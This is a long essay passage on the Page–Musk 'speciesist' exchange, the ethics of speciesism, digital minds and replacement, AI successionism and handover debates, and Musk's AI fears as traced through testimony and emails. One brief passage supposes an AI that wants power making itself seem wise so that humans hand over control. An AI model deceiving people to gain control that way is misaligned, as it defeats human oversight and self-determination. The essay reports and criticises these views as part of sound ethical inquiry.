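Tegmark's account of Page's answer differs from Musk's testimony. Tegmark reports that Musk asked Page at the party why he was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, which is nearly the same question as in the testimony. Page thought things would almost certainly go well, according to Tegmark, whereas Musk testified that Page thought a catastrophe would not matter. Page could have believed both that a disaster was very unlikely and that it would be no tragedy, but only the first belief has a witness other than Musk.

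His remark at dinner that machine consciousness was a red herring could support the opposite reading. If he meant that digital life would be valuable whether or not it felt anything, his view was more extreme than the one Isaacson reports and closer to the one in the testimony. He may just as well have meant that very intelligent machines would transform the world whether or not they were conscious, so the question made no practical difference. Tegmark does not say which he meant.

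Musk's own version also became more extreme between 2023 and 2026. He told Carlson that he had asked how to make sure humanity was okay, and that Page then called him a speciesist. In court, he said he had asked about extinction, and that Page answered the question before calling him a speciesist. Musk may have shortened the story for Carlson, or it may have changed as he retold it.

It is unlikely that Page said at the party that the death of every human would be fine, at least in such plain terms. With a crowd listening, it would probably have been the most memorable line of the night. Tegmark, who set out Page's argument in some detail two years later, does not report it. Metz and colleagues don't either, though they write that the debate left many of the guests "gobsmacked". Page could have said it to Musk on some other night in Palo Alto.

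## Is it wrong to put humans above digital minds?

Page's insult was fair only if putting humans above digital minds is a prejudice. Philosophers have argued about a similar charge since the 1970s, at first over animals, and they still disagree.

### From animals to machines

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for a leaflet against animal experiments that he circulated in Oxford. In a 1971 essay, quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, he compared it to racism, writing that "the illogicality in both forms of prejudice is of an identical sort." He argued that anyone who thinks it wrong to make innocent humans suffer on purpose must think the same about innocent members of other species.

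Peter Singer, an Australian graduate student at Oxford, contacted Ryder a few months after the leaflet came out. Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in 1975 with his book Animal Liberation. His alternative to speciesism is the equal consideration of interests, which means that similar interests count equally, whoever has them.

This does not require treating everyone alike. In *All Animals are Equal*, Singer begins with a satire of Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights. The Cambridge philosopher Thomas Taylor wrote it, asking why her arguments should not also apply to dogs, cats and horses, which he thought absurd. Singer replies that a dog has no use for a vote, but its pain matters as much as similar pain in a human. He also denied that equality depends on intelligence, writing that "Equality is a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact" in a passage quoted in *Speciesism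 and the Idea of Equality*.

Singer's principle doesn't require a biological body, so if a machine could feel pain, its pain would count too. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, proposed in a 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

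Page's accusation can then be written as an argument:

1. How much a being's interests count depends on its mental life, such as whether it can feel and want things, and not on its species.
2. A machine could have a mental life like a human's.
3. So the interests of such a machine would count as much as similar human interests.

Someone who still puts humans ahead of such a machine purely because they are human is a speciesist. The word is slightly odd, since a computer program belongs to no species, but the alleged mistake is the same.

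The conclusion applies only to machines that have such a mental life, which the software of 2015 probably did not. Intelligence alone does not entitle a machine to more consideration. On Singer's principle, a mouse has interests to consider because it can feel, but a superintelligence that felt nothing would have none.

### The replacement premise

Musk testified that Page thought human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived. Giving digital minds the same moral weight as humans does not by itself support that conclusion. Page would also have to assume that beings can be replaced without loss, so that creating one good life makes up for ending another.

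Total utilitarians naturally accept the premise, because they think the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, regardless of who has it. Suppose a world contains ten people, each with 80 units of future welfare. The resources that keep them alive could instead run 100 digital minds, each with only 10 units of future welfare. Killing the people would cause each of them fear and pain worth 5 units.

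| | The people live | The people are killed and replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten people | 10 × 80 = 800 | 10 × −5 = −50 |
| 100 digital minds | 0 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Total welfare | 800 | 950 |

The total rises by 150, although all the people are dead and no digital mind is nearly as well off as they were. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that humans and AI could share, states this reasoning bluntly before rejecting it: if one fragile human life uses resources that could support many contented digital minds, utilitarian logic implies that we should "repeal and replace ourselves entirely".

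The total does not show who loses. Each person loses 85 units, made up of the 80 they would have had and the 5 of fear and pain. The digital minds are no better off, because they would not otherwise have existed. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On his view, the killing causes a loss of 850 units that nothing offsets.

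The sum also leaves out rights. The ten people did not consent, and under most moral theories it is wrong to kill someone to make room for others, however happy the others would be. It also counts friendships, languages and unfinished projects only for the welfare they produce.

In Practical Ethics, first published in 1979, even Singer did not treat people as replaceable. He thought replaceability was most plausible for animals with no sense of their own future. Death cuts short a person's plans, and a new person with other plans does not make up for that. So someone can reject speciesism entirely and still think human extinction would be a catastrophe.

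*Eigenism* objects on different grounds, arguing that mass-produced minds add little because wellbeing has moral weight only when it is "connected" to an existing community. This would rule out replacing humanity with billions of interchangeable AI agents. But it also seems to imply that a hermit matters less than someone with many friends, which is hard to accept.

Replacement may also be unnecessary. Suppose the world has enough resources for 1,000 digital minds, and the ten people use a tenth of those resources. Killing the people gives a total of 9,950, while letting them live alongside 900 digital minds gives 9,800, about 1.5 per cent less.

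Carl Shulman and Bostrom made a similar point in their 2021 paper Sharing the World with Digital Minds. They take seriously the possibility that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. But they note that, by utilitarian standards, giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of the resources and humans the rest would be almost as good as giving digital minds everything. If AI made the world rich enough, humans might also like this split nearly as much as having everything themselves. The compromise works only if humans can rely on keeping their share, which is hard to guarantee once they are no longer in control.

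### A flicker of light

According to Isaacson, Musk first answered Page that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe and that we should not let it go out. This answer is not speciesist, because Musk was defending consciousness, the kind of mental capacity that Singer thinks matters. Of the beings known to be conscious, only humans were in danger of being replaced by machines.

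Preserving the light of consciousness is also a weak reason to defend humans in particular. If machines become conscious, the light stays on without us, which was Page's point. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, has used almost the same image to support the opposite conclusion, that AI should succeed humanity. He told a journalist for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the "light of humanity" "can go on without meat humans".

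Musk's other answer was that he was pro-human, and he added, with an expletive, that he liked humanity. This is a declaration of loyalty that does not depend on what machines can feel. On its own, it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the loyalty is justified, because racists can also say that they like their own race. The British philosopher Bernard Williams tried to explain why loyalty to humanity is more respectable than loyalty to a race.

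### Bernard Williams and the human prejudice

Williams made his case in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after he died in 2003. Before the lecture, he said that those who call concern for humanity a prejudice were themselves trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe", according to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*.

Bernard Williams argued that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People who put humans first can hold that humans are more important to us, which he called "hardly surprising", without believing that they are more important in themselves. If we hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, we try to organise a rescue for that reason alone. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, points out that we might act differently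 if we heard that the person was in a permanent vegetative state. So mental capacities seem to matter even in his own example.

Williams then asked his critics to justify their own standard, which would replace "human" with a list of capacities such as feeling, reasoning and moral choice. If those capacities matter because we value them, we value being human too. If they are simply better, he argued, the critics are assuming that our best qualities are "being cheered on by the universe".

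Williams also imagined aliens, cleverer and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would improve without our prejudices, or without us. He suspected that his opponents would have to collaborate with the aliens, since by the opponents' own standards resistance would be one more self-serving prejudice. Someone with an ethical loyalty to humanity could resist, much as a people might defend its culture against a power that wanted to absorb it. With a superintelligence in place of the aliens, this is close to the argument between Musk and Page.

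Singer accepted the challenge. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), a defence of Williams, quotes him as writing that it was "fantastic" to imagine a fair-minded, well-informed judge deciding that humanity had to be removed. But he added that if this really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our tribal instincts and agree to it. That condition makes his position very different from saying that extinction would be fine as long as AI survived.

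The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu argued that species is as arbitrary as race, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined that we discovered half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon. He thought we would probably not be much bothered, and concluded that species does not really matter to us. Grau replies that we would go on counting the silicon people as human. The everyday idea of humanity that Williams relied on is older than genetics and does not depend on it.

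This is a good reply, but it weakens the line between humans and machines. If silicon people belong to humanity because they share our way of life, some future digital minds might belong to it too. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to include them, and Musk would have to explain why his loyalty extended only to biological beings.

Savulescu also holds that moral status comes in degrees. He concluded that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" rather than continue the human line. This shows a danger in grading beings by mental ability, since the scale that puts humans above pigs would put a conscious superintelligence above humans. Singer's principle avoids this consequence because similar pain counts equally whether it is felt by a pig, a human or a superintelligence.

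Williams also attacked the impartial standpoint from which a utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare. He argued that an observer who took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both answered that such an observer would take on all the happiness as well. Grau thinks they missed Williams's point that no sane being could occupy this position, so judgments made from it have little authority over us. Singer and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument. We can add up deaths from two diseases without feeling every death, and still use the totals to decide which disease to treat first.

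The teaching notes raise a more serious problem, which is how to tell good group loyalties from bad ones. Williams knew that people have lied and committed violence in the name of ethnic loyalty. Calling humanism a loyalty shows that it is a familiar kind of attitude, but not that it is a good one. Williams also wanted people to extend their sympathy to animals, and Grau, who defends him, finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing". If a machine could suffer, being pro-human in Williams's sense would not excuse ignoring its suffering.

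### Superman and persons

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that most of us are speciesists. In a lecture described in the Uehiro blog's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he gives the example of Superman, who comes from another planet and is not human. Nobody thinks Superman matters less for that reason. Kagan concludes that we favour persons, roughly beings that can reason and are aware of themselves, whatever their species.

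If this is right, Page misdescribed how most people would feel about a digital mind that was clearly a person. They would give it the same standing as Superman. They would also be horrified by the killing of eight billion human persons, without having to assume that species matters. But Superman is an easy case because he looks human, speaks English and works alongside humans. We may not feel the same sympathy for a program running in a data centre.

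Kagan's view also has trouble with human beings who are not persons in his sense, such as people born with very severe cognitive disabilities. He suggested that a being might gain moral weight because it could have been a person, a view he calls modal personism, though he was not confident that it could be defended. McMahan objects in *On ‘Modal Personism’* that if the view covers beings that can still become persons, it has implausible implications about abortion and some animals. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan misconstrued both his argument and his principle of equal consideration.

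Modal personism is even harder to apply to software, because a programmer might be able to turn almost any program into a person by rewriting enough of it. Defenders of the view must either accept that even a spreadsheet has a little of a person's status or say how much rewriting is too much.

### Is the machine conscious?

The argument that equal minds deserve equal weight is little help if we cannot tell which machines have minds. *专家称AI不会遭受“折磨”，但人类仍应善待它*, published by IT之家 in October 2026, relayed Business Insider's interviews on this question with the philosopher Jeff Sebo and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Both thought that present-day AI is probably not conscious. Seth does not think that chatbots can suffer, and he warned against confusing intelligence with experience. Feeling pain from a hot stove, for example, is different from being able to reason about stoves.

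Sebo described two broad theories of consciousness. Biological naturalists hold that it requires a living body or brain, while computational functionalists hold that it is a kind of information processing, which silicon could do as well as neurons. The second step of Page's argument, that a machine could have a mental life like ours, is true of ordinary computers only if something like functionalism is right. If the biological naturalists are right, a superintelligence running on such computers could manage the whole world economy and feel nothing.

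Asking a chatbot whether it is conscious does not settle the question, because chatbots learn to write from human text and will talk about their feelings whether or not they have any. Sebo therefore looks at how a system works. Some computational theories treat attention, learning, memory and self-monitoring as evidence of consciousness, and current systems have versions of all four. He concludes that today's AI has a nonzero chance of being conscious, but not that it is likely to be.

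Sebo had already argued for taking that chance seriously in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report he wrote with Robert Long and eight others. They wrote that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness, and prepare policies for treating those systems with appropriate concern. None of this implies that humans should make way for machines, just as laws against cruelty to horses don't put horses above humans.

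Others think such concern is dangerous. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in an essay that AIs are "internally hollow" and must remain so for humanity to flourish. Battelle (2026) quotes the essay and mostly agrees with it in *On Suleyman’s Conjecture*. By November, Suleyman said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious, according to Landymore (2026) in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*. These positions are compatible, because someone can think that conscious machines would deserve rights and therefore not want anyone to build them.

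*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) also opposes legal personhood for AI. It argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even a conscious AI would lack the right kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. A human has one body and one continuous life, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and it is unclear whether these would be one subject or thousands. The same doubt applies to the worked example, which treats 100 digital minds as 100 separate beings.

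The total depends on whether the digital minds are conscious. If they feel nothing, killing the ten people changes the total from 800 to −50. If p is the probability that all the digital minds are conscious, and otherwise none are, the expected total after replacement is 1,000p − 50. This is higher than 800 only if p is above 0.85, so even a total utilitarian would need to be very confident that the digital minds are conscious to favor replacement.

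That protection weakens as the number of digital minds grows. If the same resources could run a million of them, each still with 10 units of welfare, a chance of less than one in ten thousand would favour killing everyone. Most people will take this as a reason to distrust the method. A utilitarian can also answer that we don't have to decide yet, because we can study machine consciousness for a century and still create digital minds afterwards, but we can't undo an extinction.

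Machine consciousness matters for judging whether a future without humans would be good, whatever Page meant by calling it a red herring. Bostrom compares a future in which nobody is conscious to "a Disneyland without children" because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

### The case for machine successors

In Life 3.0, Tegmark calls people like Page "digital utopians". They expect machines to match human intelligence within this century, perhaps within decades, and wholeheartedly welcome this for the reasons Page gave at the party. Tegmark contrasts them with techno-sceptics, who think such machines are too far off to worry about, and with his own camp, the beneficial-AI movement, which thinks a good outcome is possible but needs hard work. Someone can be a digital utopian in Tegmark's sense without wanting humans to die.

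In his 1988 book Mind Children, the roboticist Hans Moravec defended machine successors far more openly than Page has. He expected intelligent machines to work for us for a while and then, like grown children, go their own way while humanity faded out. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even the workings of individual minds. This is the most attractive form of the replacement premise, since the successors preserve much of what was valuable. But a detailed record of a dead person is not that person. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive even if the machines ran the record as a living mind.

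Sutton makes a similar comparison to children. He helped invent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work in 2025. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

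Sutton's point about DNA is sound, and Singer would agree, but people rarely object to being killed because of their DNA. The comparison with children also counts against him, because parents who hand over to their children do not expect the children to kill them. We also design AI in ways that parents do not design a child, so we are more responsible for the aims it ends up with. It is reasonable to want an off switch now if a system with bad aims might be impossible to stop later.

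Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told Jacobin that people such as Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future". He thought this should be a crime.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who interviews researchers about life after humanity, sets a stricter test than Sutton. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so impressive that people would "gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. WIRED described a symposium he held on the idea in 2025, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

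Faggella asks more of a successor than Page does in Musk's testimony, since an AI that merely outlived us would fail Faggella's test. But people would have to judge the AI's wisdom before handing over control, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason to seem wise. Terrence Deacon, a Berkeley anthropologist and one of Faggella's critics, calls current AI a "deep fake of intelligence" in the *Terrence Deacon* episode of Faggella's podcast. If Deacon is right, an AI could look like a worthy successor long before it was one.

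Page's appeal to evolution is common among these writers, and it is their weakest argument. Evolution has produced parasites and plagues as well as human beings, so something isn't better just because it comes next. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in replacement and now opposes it, thinks the factual side of the case is strong. Humans are physical systems, and he sees no scientific reason why we must always be superior to machines. That may be so, but it supports only a prediction that machines will overtake us, not a duty to step aside.

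### The debate of 2025 and 2026

For a long time, only a few researchers and futurists discussed this. In October 2025, the writer David A. Price brought it to a wider audience in The Wall Street Journal, where he called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reported in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Critics now usually call them successionists.

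That same month, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that such ideas spread because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and people feel better if they can see replacement as noble or inevitable. This explanation is plausible, especially for people who build AI for a living. It does not refute successionism, as Kulveit says, because a comforting belief can still be true.

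Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another Worthy Successor symposium, where the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that AI could be "just a tool for us". This would be a sensible policy if AI stays unconscious, but it is the attitude Page was complaining about if AI becomes conscious. Carson's option is therefore safest when combined with Suleyman's demand that nobody build conscious machines.

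Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" makes the group look small. Torres says many people who reject the label also want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Page predicted this kind of future in the Times version of the argument at the party. Whether it counts as extinction depends on whether everyone gets to choose, and on what happens to those who refuse.

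By late 2026 the argument had shifted from replacing humans to handing over control. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, found that a minority of the people building AI held what she called "successionist-lite" views, meaning they were indifferent to a future run by AIs or even preferred it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

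Handing control to AI is much less drastic than replacing humans with it, because people could go on living, perhaps very comfortably. Someone could also support it without any belief about digital minds, since they might want an unconscious AI to govern because it was incorruptible. Teslo objects that it leaves people little room to decide their own future, and this applies however kind the AI is.

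It is uncertain how many people favour a handover to AI. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety do. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing, so the figure is an impression rather than a survey result. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denied in late November that he or the company supports a handover. Williams does not believe him, citing Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders.

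Musk moved closer to Page's side in autumn 2026. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he had written on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. On 5 October 2026, five months after losing his lawsuit, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

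The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took Musk's post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines (Torres, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). The post does not quite say that, because humans could spread superintelligence and survive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that Musk was still warning about the risks. Two weeks later he told Isaacson in a podcast, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), that humans could not expect to control a machine a million times smarter than them. He thought it would treat us like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and hoped that a curious AI would find humanity worth keeping.

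Musk also agreed with the principle behind Anthropic's ban on users repeatedly acting cruelly towards its models. "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok," he wrote, as quoted in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026). He later said at an event for Tesla owners that Grok, his own company's chatbot, sometimes seemed almost to have a gun to its head during training. Seth thought Musk was anthropomorphizing Grok. Whether or not Musk was right about Grok, a strict speciesist would not have been troubled by its apparent distress.

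## Musk's fear of AI before and after the conversation

Musk had been afraid of AI for about three years when Page called him a speciesist in July 2015. He told the jury that the fear was old, so the conversation can at most have deepened it. Even that is hard to test, because Musk had already said very alarming things about AI, and other events in the same few months could have alarmed him just as much.

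### Lunch at the rocket factory

Musk's fear of AI seems to have started with Demis Hassabis. The two met in 2012 at a conference held by Peter Thiel's investment fund, and Hassabis then visited SpaceX. Over lunch in the canteen, Musk said that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. In Metz and colleagues' account, he said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists to Mars. Musk had not thought of this, and Isaacson writes that he was silent for almost a minute.

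Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. A few weeks after the lunch he described DeepMind to Page, which may have helped start the interest that led Google to buy it.

The bid that Musk and Luke Nosek put together to stop DeepMind's sale to Google never reached DeepMind's board, according to Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023). But Musk's remark to Hassabis over Skype that Page should not control the future of AI matters here because he made it a year and a half before the party. Isaacson also interviewed Hassabis, so the account of this remark is probably more reliable than most accounts of what Musk is supposed to have said to Page.

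### Warnings in public

Musk spoke publicly about his fear of AI in 2014. In June he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, and he brought up the Terminator films, as he would in court twelve years later. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to summoning a demon. In November, in a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge, he wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most, and cited DeepMind's rapid progress.

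In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The pledge was twice what he had put into DeepMind.

By the spring of 2015, Musk's fear of AI was so well known that *Here are some insane quotes about Elon Musk* (Geier, 2015) listed it among his eccentricities, next to his having divorced the same woman twice. He already sounded so worried before July 2015 that his later public statements can hardly show that he became more afraid.

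### The friend who meant well

Geier was writing about Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, which came out in May 2015 and records what Musk thought of Page before the party. Over dinner, Musk told Vance he was losing sleep over the fear that Page might be building a fleet of AI-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind. According to the extract in Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, Musk considered Page a close friend who meant well. He thought this was part of the problem, because such a nice man would assume that machines would always do what people wanted. Musk said Page "could produce something evil by accident."

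Vance's account of his dinner with Musk is the best evidence of what Musk believed beforehand, because it was in print before the party and the quarrel cannot have influenced it. BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015) quoted it on 26 May, more than seven weeks before the date Tegmark gives for the argument. The dinner was earlier still, since Musk and Vance had met to negotiate over the book. Isaacson's book came out eight years after the party, when Musk had had plenty of time to make his earlier worries fit the story.

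### The meeting with Obama

Musk says he also warned President Obama that May. In Isaacson's account, Musk met Obama alone, explained the risk and suggested regulation. Musk thought Obama understood but would not act.

Savitt challenged this story on cross-examination by asking Musk whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, Axios reported. The question was fair because Isaacson appears to have relied on Musk.

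An email from the following month gives Musk's account some indirect support. On 24 June 2015 Altman wrote to him about a "regulation letter" that they both already knew of, according to *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of messages from the lawsuit and OpenAI's website. So Musk was at least discussing AI regulation at about that time. Altman also said he was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, which suggests Musk was not eager to campaign for regulation under his own name.

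### DeepMind's ethics board

Musk and Page saw each other again about four weeks after the party, at the only meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, which Isaacson calls a safety council. The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others also attended. Musk came away thinking the board was worthless.

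If Musk was more alarmed that autumn than in the spring, this meeting explains the change at least as well as the insult does. The argument by the pool was about the distant future, while the board was a safeguard Google had promised. Musk told the jury that he became more intent on the problem after meetings with Obama and with Google failed to address the risks, which also fits this explanation.

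Hassabis came to resent the meeting for a different reason. He had hoped to manage AI's dangers by gathering the best developers in a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby's account. Hassabis was angry that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans as invited guests, then used what they heard to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI.

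Hassabis saw DeepMind's approach as a way to keep AI safe, but Musk thought it would let one laboratory rule everyone. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reports that in November 2015 Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman thought the name conveyed "the right spirit", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

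In that exchange, Musk's belief in the threat from AI was about as strong as it had been in 2014, but he was now willing to change how he spent his working time because of it. He offered the laboratory as much of his time as would be useful, even if SpaceX and Tesla got less of it. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He had said much the same about the size of the threat at MIT thirteen months earlier, and had already called it near in the comment on Edge.

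Altman also proposed a name connected with the mathematician Alan Turing. Musk liked the idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, because that "sounds too much like we are replacing humans". This remark is the closest thing to a trace of the argument with Page in Musk's published emails, but the connection is weak because anyone naming an AI laboratory might have had the same thought.

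### Musk's emails about DeepMind

DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion. Musk's emails over the next three years show him increasingly sure that DeepMind was winning. The examples in the table come from *OpenAI email archives* and The Verge's list of exhibits.

| Date | Recipients | What Musk wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 February 2016 | Sutskever, Brockman, Altman | DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years |
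| 22 February 2016 | Brockman, Altman | DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and its victory would be "really bad news" |
| December 2016 | Colleagues at Neuralink | OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman, Sutskever, Altman | OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" |
| November 2018 | Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve | He had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight and would try through Tesla instead |
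| 26 December 2018 | Sutskever, Brockman, Altman | OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands |

These messages are better evidence than testimony because Musk wrote them years before he sued, but some were meant to persuade. Brockman had asked how much to pay new researchers, and the line about mental stress comes from Musk's reply telling him to pay more. Both sides in the lawsuit also had their own reasons for releasing particular messages. OpenAI published the email of 19 February 2016 on a page arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company.

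Musk did not always act as though his priority was to hold DeepMind back. In June 2017 he hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to work at Tesla, and broke the news as "an apology and a confession", according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live blog of the trial for The Verge. In February 2018 he planned to move three or four more people. Taking staff from OpenAI weakened DeepMind's main rival, which makes sense only if Musk thought Tesla would be a better rival or if he also wanted a leading AI company of his own, and both may well be true.

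Musk also applied his old worry about Page to himself. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer. He described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI and added that he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

### Hassabis or Page?

Musk's published emails about DeepMind from these years mention Hassabis but not Page, unless Page's name is redacted. *OpenAI email archives* redacts the name of the person who, according to Musk's December 2018 email, held humanity's future, but the copy shown at the trial has "Demis".

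Brockman told the jury that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" and was "very consistent and fixated" on him. At a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, the first thing he recalled Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Hayden Field covered this testimony for The Verge, and Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* reproduces the article. If this was the dinner at the Rosewood Hotel, Musk's most pressing question a few weeks after the insult was about Hassabis.

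Brockman was a defendant, and it helped his side if Musk seemed to be pursuing a personal rivalry. He also testified that Musk agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise billions and beat Hassabis, whom Musk disliked, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026). That blog described Brockman as calm and credible, but Lopatto, who watched him for The Verge, thought he argued over every detail and avoided answering questions.

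Emails support Brockman's account of Musk's fear of Hassabis, though, so it does not depend on Brockman's manner or memory. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." They said they shared the concern, and that this was a reason not to let Musk become a dictator either. Musk replied angrily but did not dispute their description of his fear. In a 2016 email that Field quotes, Musk called a dinner with Hassabis "extremely alarming" and compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl, a televised game played by puppies.

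By February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, shared the worry. She urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, calling this the only "nonnegotiable net good action" she could see. Musk doubted he could do it in any meaningful way.

PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* asks whether the group distrusted Hassabis himself or just did not want Google to control AGI. The two motives are hard to separate in the emails, since Hassabis ran Google's best laboratory and Musk often wrote "DeepMind/Google" as though it were one opponent. But the order of events suggests that Musk's fear did not begin with Hassabis. Hassabis remembers that they "hit it off right away" in 2012, and in 2013 Musk tried to keep Hassabis's company out of Page's hands, which would have been strange if he feared Hassabis himself.

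Musk's fear of AI does seem to have changed after 2015, but not in the direction his testimony suggests. If Page's remark had shaped it, Page should be more prominent in the later emails than in Vance's book. Instead he disappears from them, and Hassabis takes his place.

Hassabis was also an odd person to fear for anyone worried that AI's makers did not care about humans, since he was the one who had warned Musk about extinction. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk again, arguing that OpenAI's plan to publish its work could make AI more dangerous. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives* found Musk's fear of Hassabis strange because Hassabis seemed to have ordinary humanist values. In the emails, Musk objects to one person or one machine having all the power, and someone as pro-human as Musk could still want that power.

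### What "deepened" could mean

The argument at the party may still have taught Musk something about Page. In Vance's book, Page mistakenly assumes that machines will always obey. In Tegmark's account of the party, Page wants digital minds to be free and objects to enslaving them. Evidence that machines might disobey could change Page's mind if he held the first view, but if he held the second, he would not necessarily see disobedience as a problem. If Musk first learned in July 2015 that Page held the second view, he had good reason to stop trying to persuade his friend, even if he thought a catastrophe no more likely than before.

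In this sense the conversation could have deepened Musk's fear. By the end of 2014 he had already expressed that fear, his distrust of Page's control over AI, and his belief that the danger was near, so the conversation cannot have given him any of these. No one can say how much difference it made, because Musk left no estimates of the risk from just before and just after the party, and the ethics board met too soon afterwards to separate the meeting's effect from the conversation's. If Page had already said the same things late at night in Palo Alto, Musk knew even his views on digital freedom before the party. A message from late July or early August 2015 in which Musk complained about Page would help a great deal, but the published emails don't include one.

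## From the argument to the founding of OpenAI

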